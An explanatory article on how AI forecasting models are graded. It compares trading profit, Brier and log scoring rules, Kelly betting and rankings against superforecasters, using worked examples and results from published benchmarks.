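# Trading profit, proper scoring rules and rankings against humans as ways to grade AI forecasters

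## What are the three ways to grade an AI forecaster?

An AI forecaster is a program, usually built around a large language model, that estimates how likely a future event is. A single outcome can't show whether an estimate was right. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the model may have misjudged the weather, or 70% may have been the right probability. So researchers grade many forecasts together, in three main ways. They can let the model bet on live markets and measure its profit. They can put its probabilities into a formula, called a scoring rule, that compares each one with what happened. Or they can ask people the same questions and rank the model against them.

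Most of the forecasts answer binary questions, such as "Will more than 8 inches of snow fall in New York City on March 15?" Each question settles as yes or no by a stated date. The forecast p is the probability the forecaster gives to yes, and the outcome x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. There is also a true probability, p*, which nobody can observe. Most of the difficulty in grading forecasters comes from having to compare p with x instead of p*.

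### Contracts and prices

In a prediction market, people trade event contracts on yes-or-no questions. A "Yes" contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" contract does the reverse. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a trader who buys Yes on a snowfall question at 0.75 dollars. Ten inches of snow then fall, and the trader collects 1 dollar, a profit of 0.25 dollars. Someone who thought snow 80% likely would be glad to buy at 0.75, and someone who thought it 60% likely would be glad to sell, so the price settles somewhere among the traders' opinions, which is why people read it as the market's probability, q.

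These markets were tiny until recently. US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice from the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The magazine Asterisk (2026) puts trading on the two big venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, at billions of dollars a month, with sports making up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. A benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi will therefore mostly test sports forecasts unless its makers correct for that.

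On an order book, traders deal with each other by posting offers to buy (bids) or sell (asks). The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. Polymarket gives the example of a best bid of 0.34 and a best ask of 0.40. The site displays the midpoint, 0.37, as the probability, but traders may not be able to trade at that price. Anyone who wants to trade immediately has to buy at 0.40 or sell at 0.34. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.39 therefore disagrees with the market but has no profitable trade to make right away. The forecaster can instead place a limit order, an offer at a chosen price that stays in the book until someone accepts it, which may never happen. Large orders also use up the best offers and move on to worse ones. Traders call this price impact, and it is severe in a thin market, where there are few offers.

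An automated market maker does away with the need for a counterparty. It is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The best-known design comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. For a binary question that opens at 0.50, if traders have so far bought y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the price of Yes is

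q = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b is a constant that the market's sponsor picks. Suppose b is 100 and the price is 0.50. A trader who believes 0.60 can buy about 41 Yes contracts before the price gets there, paying about 22 dollars in total, or 0.55 each. If the event happens the trader gains about 18 dollars, and otherwise loses the 22. With b at 1,000 the same price move takes ten times the money. The sponsor bears the cost of all this, and with b at 100 can lose at most 69 dollars (b times the natural logarithm of 2).

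Under Hanson's design, a trader's profit is exactly b times the improvement in log score (defined below) from the old price to the new one, so profit and log score give the same grade. An order book has no such link between profit and score. The difference is easy to miss because Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, a benchmark in which AI models trade with real money, call Hanson's rule the theoretical foundation of exchanges like Kalshi and Polymarket. Polymarket has used both designs, as Parshant (2025) explains in a master's thesis, and it now runs an order book.

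### The two scores

Counting how often a forecaster's best guess comes true can hide overconfidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.6, Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both would predict yes and be right 60% of the time, although Bob is badly overconfident.

The Brier score does separate Alice and Bob. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome x, (p − x)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. Alice can expect 0.24 and Bob 0.40. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score and applied it to rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and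 for "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its scores are double today's for binary questions.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the probability given to yes, the score is ln p after a yes and ln(1 − p) after a no. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Answering 0.5 to every question scores −0.69. According to the *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus, 100% on the right answer scores 0 and 0% on the right answer scores minus infinity. A single score of minus infinity makes the forecaster's average minus infinity, however good the other forecasts are.

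Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected grade by stating the probability it really believes.

A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. The best expected score on fair coin flips is 0.25, which would be very poor on questions whose answers are nearly certain. One remedy is to score the market price on the same questions and take the difference. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that collects probabilities and places no bets, does this with the Brier score. If the market gives an event a probability of 0.60, the AI gives it 0.80, and it happens, the market scores 0.16 and the AI scores 0.04, so the score gap is +0.12 in the AI's favour. An AI that copies the market price gets a gap of zero.

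### Profit, return and the Sharpe ratio

Profit is the money a trader gains or loses after fees. Calculating it before every contract has settled requires a value for the open ones. Zhang and colleagues gave each model an account of 10,000 dollars and valued open positions at the current bid, the price at which the model could sell at once. A model that buys 100 contracts at 0.40 dollars when the bid is 0.34 is therefore down 6 dollars as soon as the trade goes through. Return is profit divided by the money put in, here the starting 10,000 dollars.

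Zhang and colleagues also report a win rate, the share of closed trades that made money. They rightly treat it as secondary, since a trader who buys only at 95 cents and wins nine times out of ten still loses 5 cents per contract on average.

Other benchmarks, such as Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, simulate the trading. For each market, Yang and colleagues take the model's probability, put an imaginary dollar on whichever side it favours at the quoted price, and record the payout. An average payout of 1 is break-even. Using the same betting strategy for every model makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves out most of what makes trading hard.

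Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that trading profit reflects timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. Zhang and colleagues defend it because a trader earns nothing by agreeing with the crowd. A model that buys at 0.20 and turns out right, for example, was right where the market was wrong. This is a fair argument for preferring profit to raw scores, but a weaker one for preferring it to the score gap, which also gives no credit for agreeing with the crowd and doesn't depend on how much anyone staked.

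The Sharpe ratio is meant to adjust profit for risk. It is the mean return, minus the return on a riskless asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Yang and colleagues treat not betting as the riskless choice. Doubling every stake doubles the profit but doesn't change the ratio. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* warns that the ratio assumes two numbers, in effect an average and a spread, are enough to describe a portfolio. That assumption suits event contracts poorly, since a strategy of buying near-certainties produces many small gains and an occasional loss of the whole stake.

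### Rank among humans

Researchers rank an AI against humans by scoring both sets of forecasts on the same or comparable questions and sorting the results. The ranking therefore rewards whatever the underlying score rewards, but it also depends on who else took part. Some sites build the comparison into the score itself. For example, the Peer score on Metaculus compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question, which makes up for some questions being harder than others.

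AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The main benchmark that includes superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI, a research group, describes ForecastBench's scale as difficulty-adjusted, running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median on the benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. At that point, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' own predictions in 2024.

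### One example through all the grades

Suppose an AI and one human answer three questions that also trade on a market.

| Question | Market price | AI | Human | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | no |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | no |

To turn the forecasts into bets, each forecaster buys one contract per question, Yes if the forecast is above the price of Yes and No if it is below. There are no fees and no spread. The AI buys Yes on A for 0.50 and gains 0.50. It buys No on B for 0.80 and gains 0.20. It buys Yes on C for 0.90 and loses the full 0.90.

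| Grade | AI | Market price | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.367 | 0.238 |
| Mean log score (closer to 0 is better) | −1.20 | −1.07 | −0.65 |
| Profit in dollars | −0.20 | no bets | +1.60 |
| Sharpe ratio of the three profits | −0.09 | no bets | 1.52 |

The AI narrowly beat the market on the Brier score but did worse on the log score, which penalizes the AI's 0.95 on question C much more than the market's 0.90. The AI also lost $0.20 on the $2.20 it paid for its contracts, a return of −9%. The human did better than the AI by every grade.

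Even the loss depends on how the AI sizes its bets, which has nothing to do with forecasting. If it puts $1.00 on each question instead of buying one contract, it gains $1.00 on A and $0.25 on B and loses $1.00 on C. It ends up $0.25 ahead with the same probabilities, prices and outcomes.

The example shows only that the grades can disagree about the same forecasts. Three questions are too few to prove anything about skill. If the outcome of question C had been yes, the AI would have come first on both scores and made more money than the human (0.80 dollars against 0.60).

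Scoring rules and trading returns rank models differently in practice. Yang and colleagues graded 23 models from 2025 and earlier, counting different settings of the same model separately, and ranked them together with the market price. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came first by Brier score, sixth by average return and eleventh by Sharpe ratio. Claude Opus 4.1 came tenth, first and fourteenth on the same measures. It's hard to know how much the order by return means, though, because luck could easily account for the difference between these two models. GPT-5's average payout per dollar was 0.943, with a margin of error of 0.042, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 0.982, with a margin of error of 0.093.

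Anyone reading a leaderboard needs to know what the two scores reward, what they overlook, and when the more accurate forecaster also earns more. They also need to know how many questions it takes before a lead is meaningful, and whether a trader can make money in a weak market while knowing little about the events. Finally, they need to know what matching a panel of people shows, and what a model will learn to do if a developer trains it on one of these grades.

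## What do the Brier and log scores reward, and what do they miss?

Both scores reward a forecaster for stating its real belief, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose an event has true probability p* and the forecaster states p. With probability p* the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p* it doesn't happen and the score is p². The expected score is

p* × (1 − p)² + (1 − p*) × p² = (p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*).

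The forecaster controls only the (p − p*)² term of the expected Brier score. Lower scores are better, and this term is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting p*. A forecaster that doesn't know p* can do the same calculation with its own belief in place of p*, and it expects the best score from reporting that belief.

The remaining part, p*(1 − p*), is the lowest average score a forecaster can achieve. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance.

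For the log score, the expected value is p* ln p + (1 − p*) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p* − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive while p is below p* and negative above it, so the expected score peaks at p = p*. Higher is better here, so the limit is a ceiling: −0.69 for a fair coin and −0.33 for a 90% event. A forecaster who states something other than p* falls short of the ceiling by

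p* ln(p*/p) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*)/(1 − p)),

which information theorists call the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Nobody knows the lowest expected Brier score a forecaster could achieve on real questions, but it clearly differs between subjects. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets on sports beat that by 0.04, and professional forecasters on Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, beat it by 0.13. According to the post, the gain is smaller in sports because leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Luck aside, the lowest achievable score can't be higher than what good forecasters already achieve, so it is at most about 0.21 in sports and 0.12 on Metaculus. A Brier score of 0.20 would therefore be excellent on the sports questions but mediocre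 on the Metaculus ones.

### The general recipe

The two scores are cases of one construction. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a rigorous version of a result that they credit to the computer scientist John McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage. Take any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upward everywhere. When a forecaster states p, draw the tangent to the curve at p. If the event happens, pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at 1, and otherwise pay its height at 0:

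S(p, yes) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)
S(p, no) = G(p) − pG′(p)

The tangent is a straight line, so the expected payment is its height at p*. A curve that bends upward lies above each of its tangents except where they touch. The expected payment is therefore at most G(p*), and the forecaster gets that much only by stating p*. The theorem also includes the converse, that every strictly proper score comes from a curve like this, apart from some badly behaved cases. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign flipped, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score.

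A wrong forecast worsens the expected score by the vertical gap at p* between the curve and the tangent, so errors matter more where the curve bends more sharply. The Brier curve has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. For the log score, the second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01.

The Brier and log scores can be read as measures of the harm bad forecasts do to decisions. Suppose someone can insure against a loss and should do so whenever the probability of the loss is above the premium per dollar of cover. A bad forecast does harm only if it puts the probability on the wrong side of that threshold. Schervish (1989), as described by Gneiting and Raftery, showed in effect that a proper score adds up the harm from all such decisions, with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts about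 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 1% as on one of 50%.

### Rare events and infinite penalties

Suppose the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier score gets worse by 0.009², or about 0.00008, the same penalty as for giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads. The expected log score gets worse by 0.014, about the same penalty as for giving the coin a 58% chance. The log score suits an insurer better here, since a company that prices cover at 0.1% will collect a tenth of what it pays out. The difference between the scores hardly matters for someone forecasting football matches.

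The log score also penalises understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same amount. If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% each add 0.00008 to the expected Brier penalty, but 1.9% adds only 0.0026 to the expected log penalty, much less than 0.1% does. A forecaster unsure whether a risk is 0.1% or 1% therefore loses much less under the log score by leaning towards 1%.

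As p approaches zero, ln p falls without limit, so one confident mistake can greatly lower the average score. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, deals with this by reporting the average of the worst 10% of cases next to the overall average. A more common approach is clipping, which sets a minimum for the probability used in the score. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, uses a minimum of 0.001, so no question can score below −6.9.

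*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper about training language models to forecast, includes a proof that clipping the log score at a floor makes it improper. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.2% chance has an expected score of −0.0144 for stating 0.2% and −0.0138 for stating 0%. Stating 0% does better because it earns a perfect 0 if the event doesn't happen, and the floor limits the penalty if it does. The same is true for any belief below about 0.27%. The gain is never more than about 0.001 per question, so this matters little for a leaderboard unless most of its questions are near-certain.

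A grader can avoid the problem by clipping forecasts before scoring them, so that 0 becomes 0.001 and 1 becomes 0.999. Honesty is still optimal, but all forecasts below 0.001 earn the same score, so a forecaster gets no credit for distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-two-thousand risk.

The Brier and log scores are both proper, so propriety doesn't settle which to use. The choice matters even in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got measurably different models when they trained with one score rather than the other.

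### Calibration and discrimination

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found in 1973 that the Brier score can be split into three parts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a derivation that also serves as instructions for splitting the score.

Group the forecasts by stated probability, and work out how often the event happened in each group. Then score three sets of forecasts: the originals, a recalibrated set in which each group's actual frequency replaces the stated probability, and a constant set that gives the overall frequency b for every question. The improvement from the original to the recalibrated forecasts is the calibration error. The improvement from the constant to the recalibrated forecasts is the discrimination. The score of the constant forecasts is b(1 − b), the uncertainty.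 So

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated probability and how often events occurred in its group. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the group frequencies and the base rate, b.

An example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows why the parts of Murphy's split should be read together. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and a benchmark includes a question for each one on whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The split for each forecaster is as follows.

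| | 1% for everyone | 10% for front-runners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score | −0.056 | −0.032 |

The forecaster who knows nothing about the cardinals is perfectly calibrated, while the one who picked out the front-runners is poorly calibrated because it gave them a one in ten chance and one in five won. Paleka and colleagues take this as a warning against grading forecasters by calibration. The Brier and log scores both give the better score to the forecaster who picked out the front-runners.

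The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who knows only how often the answer is yes. Good forecasters beat it, so it is not the floor described at the start of this section.

Models state many different probabilities, so researchers group real forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the score. Very narrow bins cause a worse problem. If every forecast is alone in its bin, the frequency in the bin is just the outcome, and any forecaster appears to discriminate perfectly. Siegert suggests other ways of recalibrating, such as logistic regression, that avoid this. Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score, not just the Brier score, can be split into these three parts.

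### Base rates

The uncertainty term b(1 − b) depends only on the questions, so forecasters tend to get lower Brier scores on a benchmark full of unlikely events. Someone who always states the correct base rate b scores 0.25 on questions where b is 50%, and 0.0475 where it is 5%.

Paleka and colleagues point out that averaging Brier scores over mixed questions can undervalue skill at predicting rare events. In their example, 50 questions have a base rate of 50% and 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate on the others scores 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows only the base rate on the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. The log score shrinks this gap without reversing it. If the second forecaster is calibrated and always says about 82% or 18% on the 50% questions,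 the first averages −0.347 and the second −0.338. I think this is a problem with averaging more than with the Brier score, and scoring rare and common events separately solves most of it.

The base rate is also a useful benchmark, because a model that can't beat it has gained nothing from reading the questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026) made this comparison on Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They gave six models only the question, with no search or market price, and compared each model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the overall frequency of yes. The results below are for questions that settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, about 1,500 for most models.

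| Model | Brier score | Base rate's score | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |

The four Claude models beat the base rate by 11 to 15%. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from it, and the smaller one did worse than a constant forecast. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

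Li and colleagues chose the June 2025 date so that the answers wouldn't be in the models' training data, but it is too early for some of the models. They list training data running to August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and to January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Any leaked answers should have helped these two, but Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March 2025, scored best. A more serious gap is that the study includes no market prices. It shows that the Claude models' forecasts contained some information about the outcomes, but not whether they contained any that traders lacked.

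### Wrongly settled questions

The proofs that the Brier and log scores are proper assume that the recorded outcome is what really happened, but the record is sometimes wrong. Paleka and colleagues mention disputed settlements on Polymarket and an error rate of 1 to 5% in a set of questions that an automated search system settled.

If a fraction e of outcomes are flipped at random when they are recorded, an event with true probability p* is recorded as a yes with probability e + (1 − 2e)p*. A proper score then rewards forecasting that probability instead of p*, because it is proper for predicting what was recorded, not what actually happened. For example, if 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and the true probability is 1%, the forecast with the best expected score is about 3%.

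Flipped outcomes affect the log score more than the Brier score, because they include some that forecasters rightly thought nearly impossible. Paleka and colleagues work out a case where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction e of outcomes is wrong. A forecaster can then improve its expected log score by keeping every forecast between 2e/(1 + 2e) and one minus that, which is 9% to 91% when 5% of outcomes are wrong. The gain is only about 0.005 per question, but it would be larger on a benchmark made up mostly of near-certain questions.

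### Copying the market price

A model that looks up the market price and repeats it earns the market's score, which is usually good. A model that reached the same number by its own research would get the same Brier and log scores, so neither score distinguishes the two. Paleka and colleagues note that this makes many comparisons between AI and human crowds circular, because the crowd's forecast is often in the model's training data or search results.

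ForecastBench offers direct evidence, because its makers ran many models both with and without the market price in the prompt. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) compared the pairs from the July 2024 round. All 17 base models scored better with the price, by a median of 0.033. On that round's market questions, 14 of the top 15 entries had the price in their prompts. The best of all 130 entries, a version of GPT-4o with the price, scored 0.100, while the price alone scored 0.069 (lower is better).

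The simplest repair is the score gap, the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the Alpha Score. Its expected value on one question is

(q − p*)² − (p − p*)².

The floor p*(1 − p*) has cancelled out, so the gap corrects for hard questions. The Alpha Score is proper because the forecaster can't change the market's part of it. Dividing by the market's score gives a percentage improvement, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios, known as skill scores, are generally improper, with an incentive to misreport that fades as the number of questions grows.

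Under Murphy's decomposition, a positive Alpha Score means the forecaster discriminates better than the market, has a smaller calibration error, or both. Distinguishing a small positive score from luck takes hundreds of questions or more.

The result also depends on which market price is subtracted. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares language models with traders on the play-money site Manifold, treats the closing price as an unfair comparison because it reflects news up to the moment of settlement. Its fairer comparison uses the last price before each model's training data ended. For markets with no bets by then, it uses the opening price, which is easy to beat because it is 0.5 unless the market's creator chose another number.

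Subtraction doesn't fix the ranking. If all the forecasters answer the same questions, the market's Brier score is one fixed number, so subtracting each forecaster's score from it leaves them in the same order. This follows from simple algebra, and Vaticinus confirmed it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The Alpha Score does show whether anyone beat the market, because matching the market gives a score of zero. But a forecaster that copies the market still ranks above an independent one that does slightly worse than the market.

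### Testing for information beyond the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something the market doesn't. To see how, mix the two forecasts, with weight w on the forecaster and 1 − w on the price. The Brier score of the mixture is

(1 − w) × market's score + w × forecaster's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average of (p − q)². For a small enough w, the mixture beats the market whenever the forecaster trails it by less than D. Suppose the market scores 0.10, the forecaster 0.12, and D is 0.03. Giving the forecaster a weight of one sixth brings the score down to about 0.099. A copier has a D of zero and can't improve anything.

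This suggests a test in which a regression chooses the weight. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran it on their own language-model system. On a set of liquid markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the regression still gave the system about a third of the weight, and the mixture was more accurate than either. By the formula above, that weight means the system's score was worse than the market's by about a third of D.

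Vaticinus used a related test and got a much bleaker result. For each model and prompt, it fitted one logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the model's forecast. It then measured how much adding the forecast improved the average log score. Adding even random noise to a regression improves the fit by 1/(2N) on average, where N is the number of questions, so Vaticinus subtracted that amount.

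The data cover 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, made by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. After the correction, the models improved on the price by an average of only 0.0012 in log score, and newer models did no better than older ones. To show that a larger improvement was possible, Vaticinus ran the same test on 23 superforecasters from the July 2024 round and found an improvement of 0.091.

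Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it may benefit from a finding that ordinary models add nothing. Its scripts and the underlying forecasts are public, and the published figures are at least consistent with each other. For example, the superforecasters answered about 28 questions each, which calls for a correction of 0.018, and the corrected figure of 0.091 is lower than the raw figure of 0.109 by that amount.

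The claim about newer models is less well supported than the claim about older ones. Rounds in 2024 and 2025 had around 250 settled market questions, but rounds in 2026 had only 40 to 100. The correction for rounds that small is between 0.005 and 0.0125, several times larger than the effect itself, so the result for the newest models depends heavily on the correction being right. Vaticinus checks the correction with a method that doesn't need one, fitting the regressions on half the questions and scoring them on the other half, but reports the result only for July 2024.

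The human figure is even less reliable, because it comes from one round and 56 questions. The market price did unusually badly on those questions, scoring 0.131 against 0.069 on the full set. If the prices were well calibrated, even the most uncertain set consistent with the averages Vaticinus gives would be expected to score no worse than 0.123. The superforecasters therefore had more room than usual to improve on the price. The models had the same opportunity and didn't take it, which counts in Vaticinus's favour, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 0.004 to 0.177.

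The test can't replace a leaderboard either, because it can be used to assess a large group of models but not to identify the best one. When Vaticinus split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 when based on Brier score and 0.09 when based on information beyond the price.

This result may differ from that of Alur and colleagues because they tested different systems. Vaticinus mainly tested models answering a standard prompt. Outside teams also entered systems that do research with tools, and these added 0.0040 on average, although the figure drops to about zero without their best round. The market matters too. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) covers bets on whether particular words will come up in a company's earnings call, where a mixture of market price and model forecast predicted better than the price alone.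 *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that models added less where more people had taken part in the market or crowd forecast. That is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a busy market has already used most of the information that a model can find.

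## When does a more accurate forecast earn more money?

Under some market rules, a forecaster's profit is proportional to the score gap. In Hanson's automated market maker, for example, profit is b times the improvement in log score, because a trader who replaces the current price with a new forecast receives the new forecast's score and pays the old one's. In the earlier example, where b is 100 and a trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60, the expected profit is 2 dollars if 0.60 is the true probability. Moving the price in several small steps costs the same as moving it in one. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader as in effect paying the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the last one.

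The design works with other proper scores too. In a Brier version, the price rises linearly as a trader buys. With b at 1, a trader who moves the price from q to p buys 2(p − q) contracts and pays an average of (p + q)/2 for each. If the outcome is yes, the profit is 2(p − q) × (1 − (p + q)/2), which equals (1 − q)² − (1 − p)², the gap between the Brier scores of q and p.

### Kelly betting and the log score

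Score and profit also coincide for a bettor who sizes bets by a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth, given the bettor's own probabilities. Suppose Yes costs q and No costs 1 − q, with no spread or fee. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a bettor whose forecast p is above q should put the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its wealth on Yes, and one whose forecast is below q should put (q − p)/q on No. At a price of 0.50, a bettor with a forecast of 0.60 should put a fifth of its wealth on Yes.

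In both cases the bettor ends up with p/q times its old wealth after a yes, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) times its old wealth after a no. The logarithms of these two factors are the log-score gaps for the two outcomes. Over a series of bets the factors multiply and their logarithms add, so

ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = sum of the log-score gaps.

This holds for the actual outcomes as well as on average. A bettor whose log score beats the market's by 0.01 per question multiplies its wealth by about 2.7 over 100 questions.

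The expected growth per bet is p* ln(p/q) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p* is the true probability, p the forecast and q the price. In *KellyBench*, a sports-betting benchmark for AI models, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) write this as the price's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth minus the forecast's. Wealth therefore grows in the long run if the forecasts diverge less from the truth than the prices do. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes this equivalence as standard in forecasting and traces it to a 2002 paper by Roulston and Smith.

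The identity also shows that a small lead in log score earns little money. A Kelly bettor who beat the price by 0.0012 in log score, the average improvement that Vaticinus found for language models, would grow their bankroll by about 0.12% per question. Near a price of 0.50, a bettor would get the same growth if their probability were correct and differed from the price by 2.5 cents. If each contract cost one cent more than the fair price, the growth would fall to about 0.04%.

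Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that when every trader bets by Kelly's rule, the price is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders with equal wealth forecast 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 0.6. If the answer is yes, the first trader ends up with two thirds of the money. If the same question comes up again, the price will be about 0.67, although neither trader has changed its forecast.

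As accurate traders gain money, they gain influence over the price, which moves towards their forecasts and leaves them less to gain. A trader who starts with 1% of all the money can never beat the market's total log score by more than 4.6, because at that point it would own all the money. This limit assumes no new money comes in, which isn't true of real exchanges, but it shows why a lasting profit is harder to earn among skilled traders.

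### A better score and a worse bet

Without these special bet sizes, the more accurate of two forecasters can earn less. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 0.6, the price is 0.50, and the two forecasters say 0.45 and 0.90. The forecast of 0.45 is closer to the true probability, but it is below the price, so that forecaster buys No even though Yes is underpriced.

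| | Forecast of 0.45 | Forecast of 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Brier score (market price: 0.25) | 0.2625 | 0.33 |
| Contract it buys | No | Yes |
| Expected profit on one contract | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Expected change in wealth, full Kelly | −2% | +16% |
| Expected change in log wealth, full Kelly | −0.03 | −0.29 |

The last two rows use the full Kelly stake, which is 80% of the bettor's wealth for the forecast of 0.90. A yes multiplies that wealth by 1.8, and a no multiplies it by 0.2. The expected gain is 16% per bet, but the expected logarithm of wealth falls by 0.29. A bettor who starts with 100 dollars and makes ten such bets, winning six and losing four as the true probability implies, ends with about 5 dollars. The average over all bettors in this position is about 441 dollars because a very few win nearly every time and become rich, while almost everyone who keeps betting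 is ruined.

So the forecaster who says 0.90 earns more than the other forecaster with one-contract bets, but typically does far worse with full Kelly bets. Full Kelly betting ranks the two in the same order as the log score, as the identity implies.

Many bettors protect themselves by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is the same as moving the forecast towards the price and then betting full Kelly. In the example, a quarter of the Kelly stake for a forecast of 0.90 equals the full Kelly stake for a forecast of 0.60. Because 0.60 is the true probability, this stake makes the bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible. Half the Kelly stake is still slightly too large for wealth to grow. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, used fractional Kelly for this protection. Benter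 also limited his bets because large ones moved the odds.

If the price is 0.50 and the true probability is higher, moving a forecast of 0.45 any fraction of the way towards the price won't make it profitable, because the forecast never rises above the price. A single small bet has a positive expected profit only if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

Neither forecaster in this example beats the market's Brier score of 0.25. To beat the market in expectation on a single binary question, a forecaster has to be on the right side of the price. If the price q were between the forecast p and the true probability p*, p would be further from p* than q is, and every proper score would give the forecast a worse expected score than the price. The example is therefore a good argument against predicting profits from a leaderboard of raw Brier scores, but it doesn't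 show that a forecaster can beat the price on a question and still choose the wrong side.

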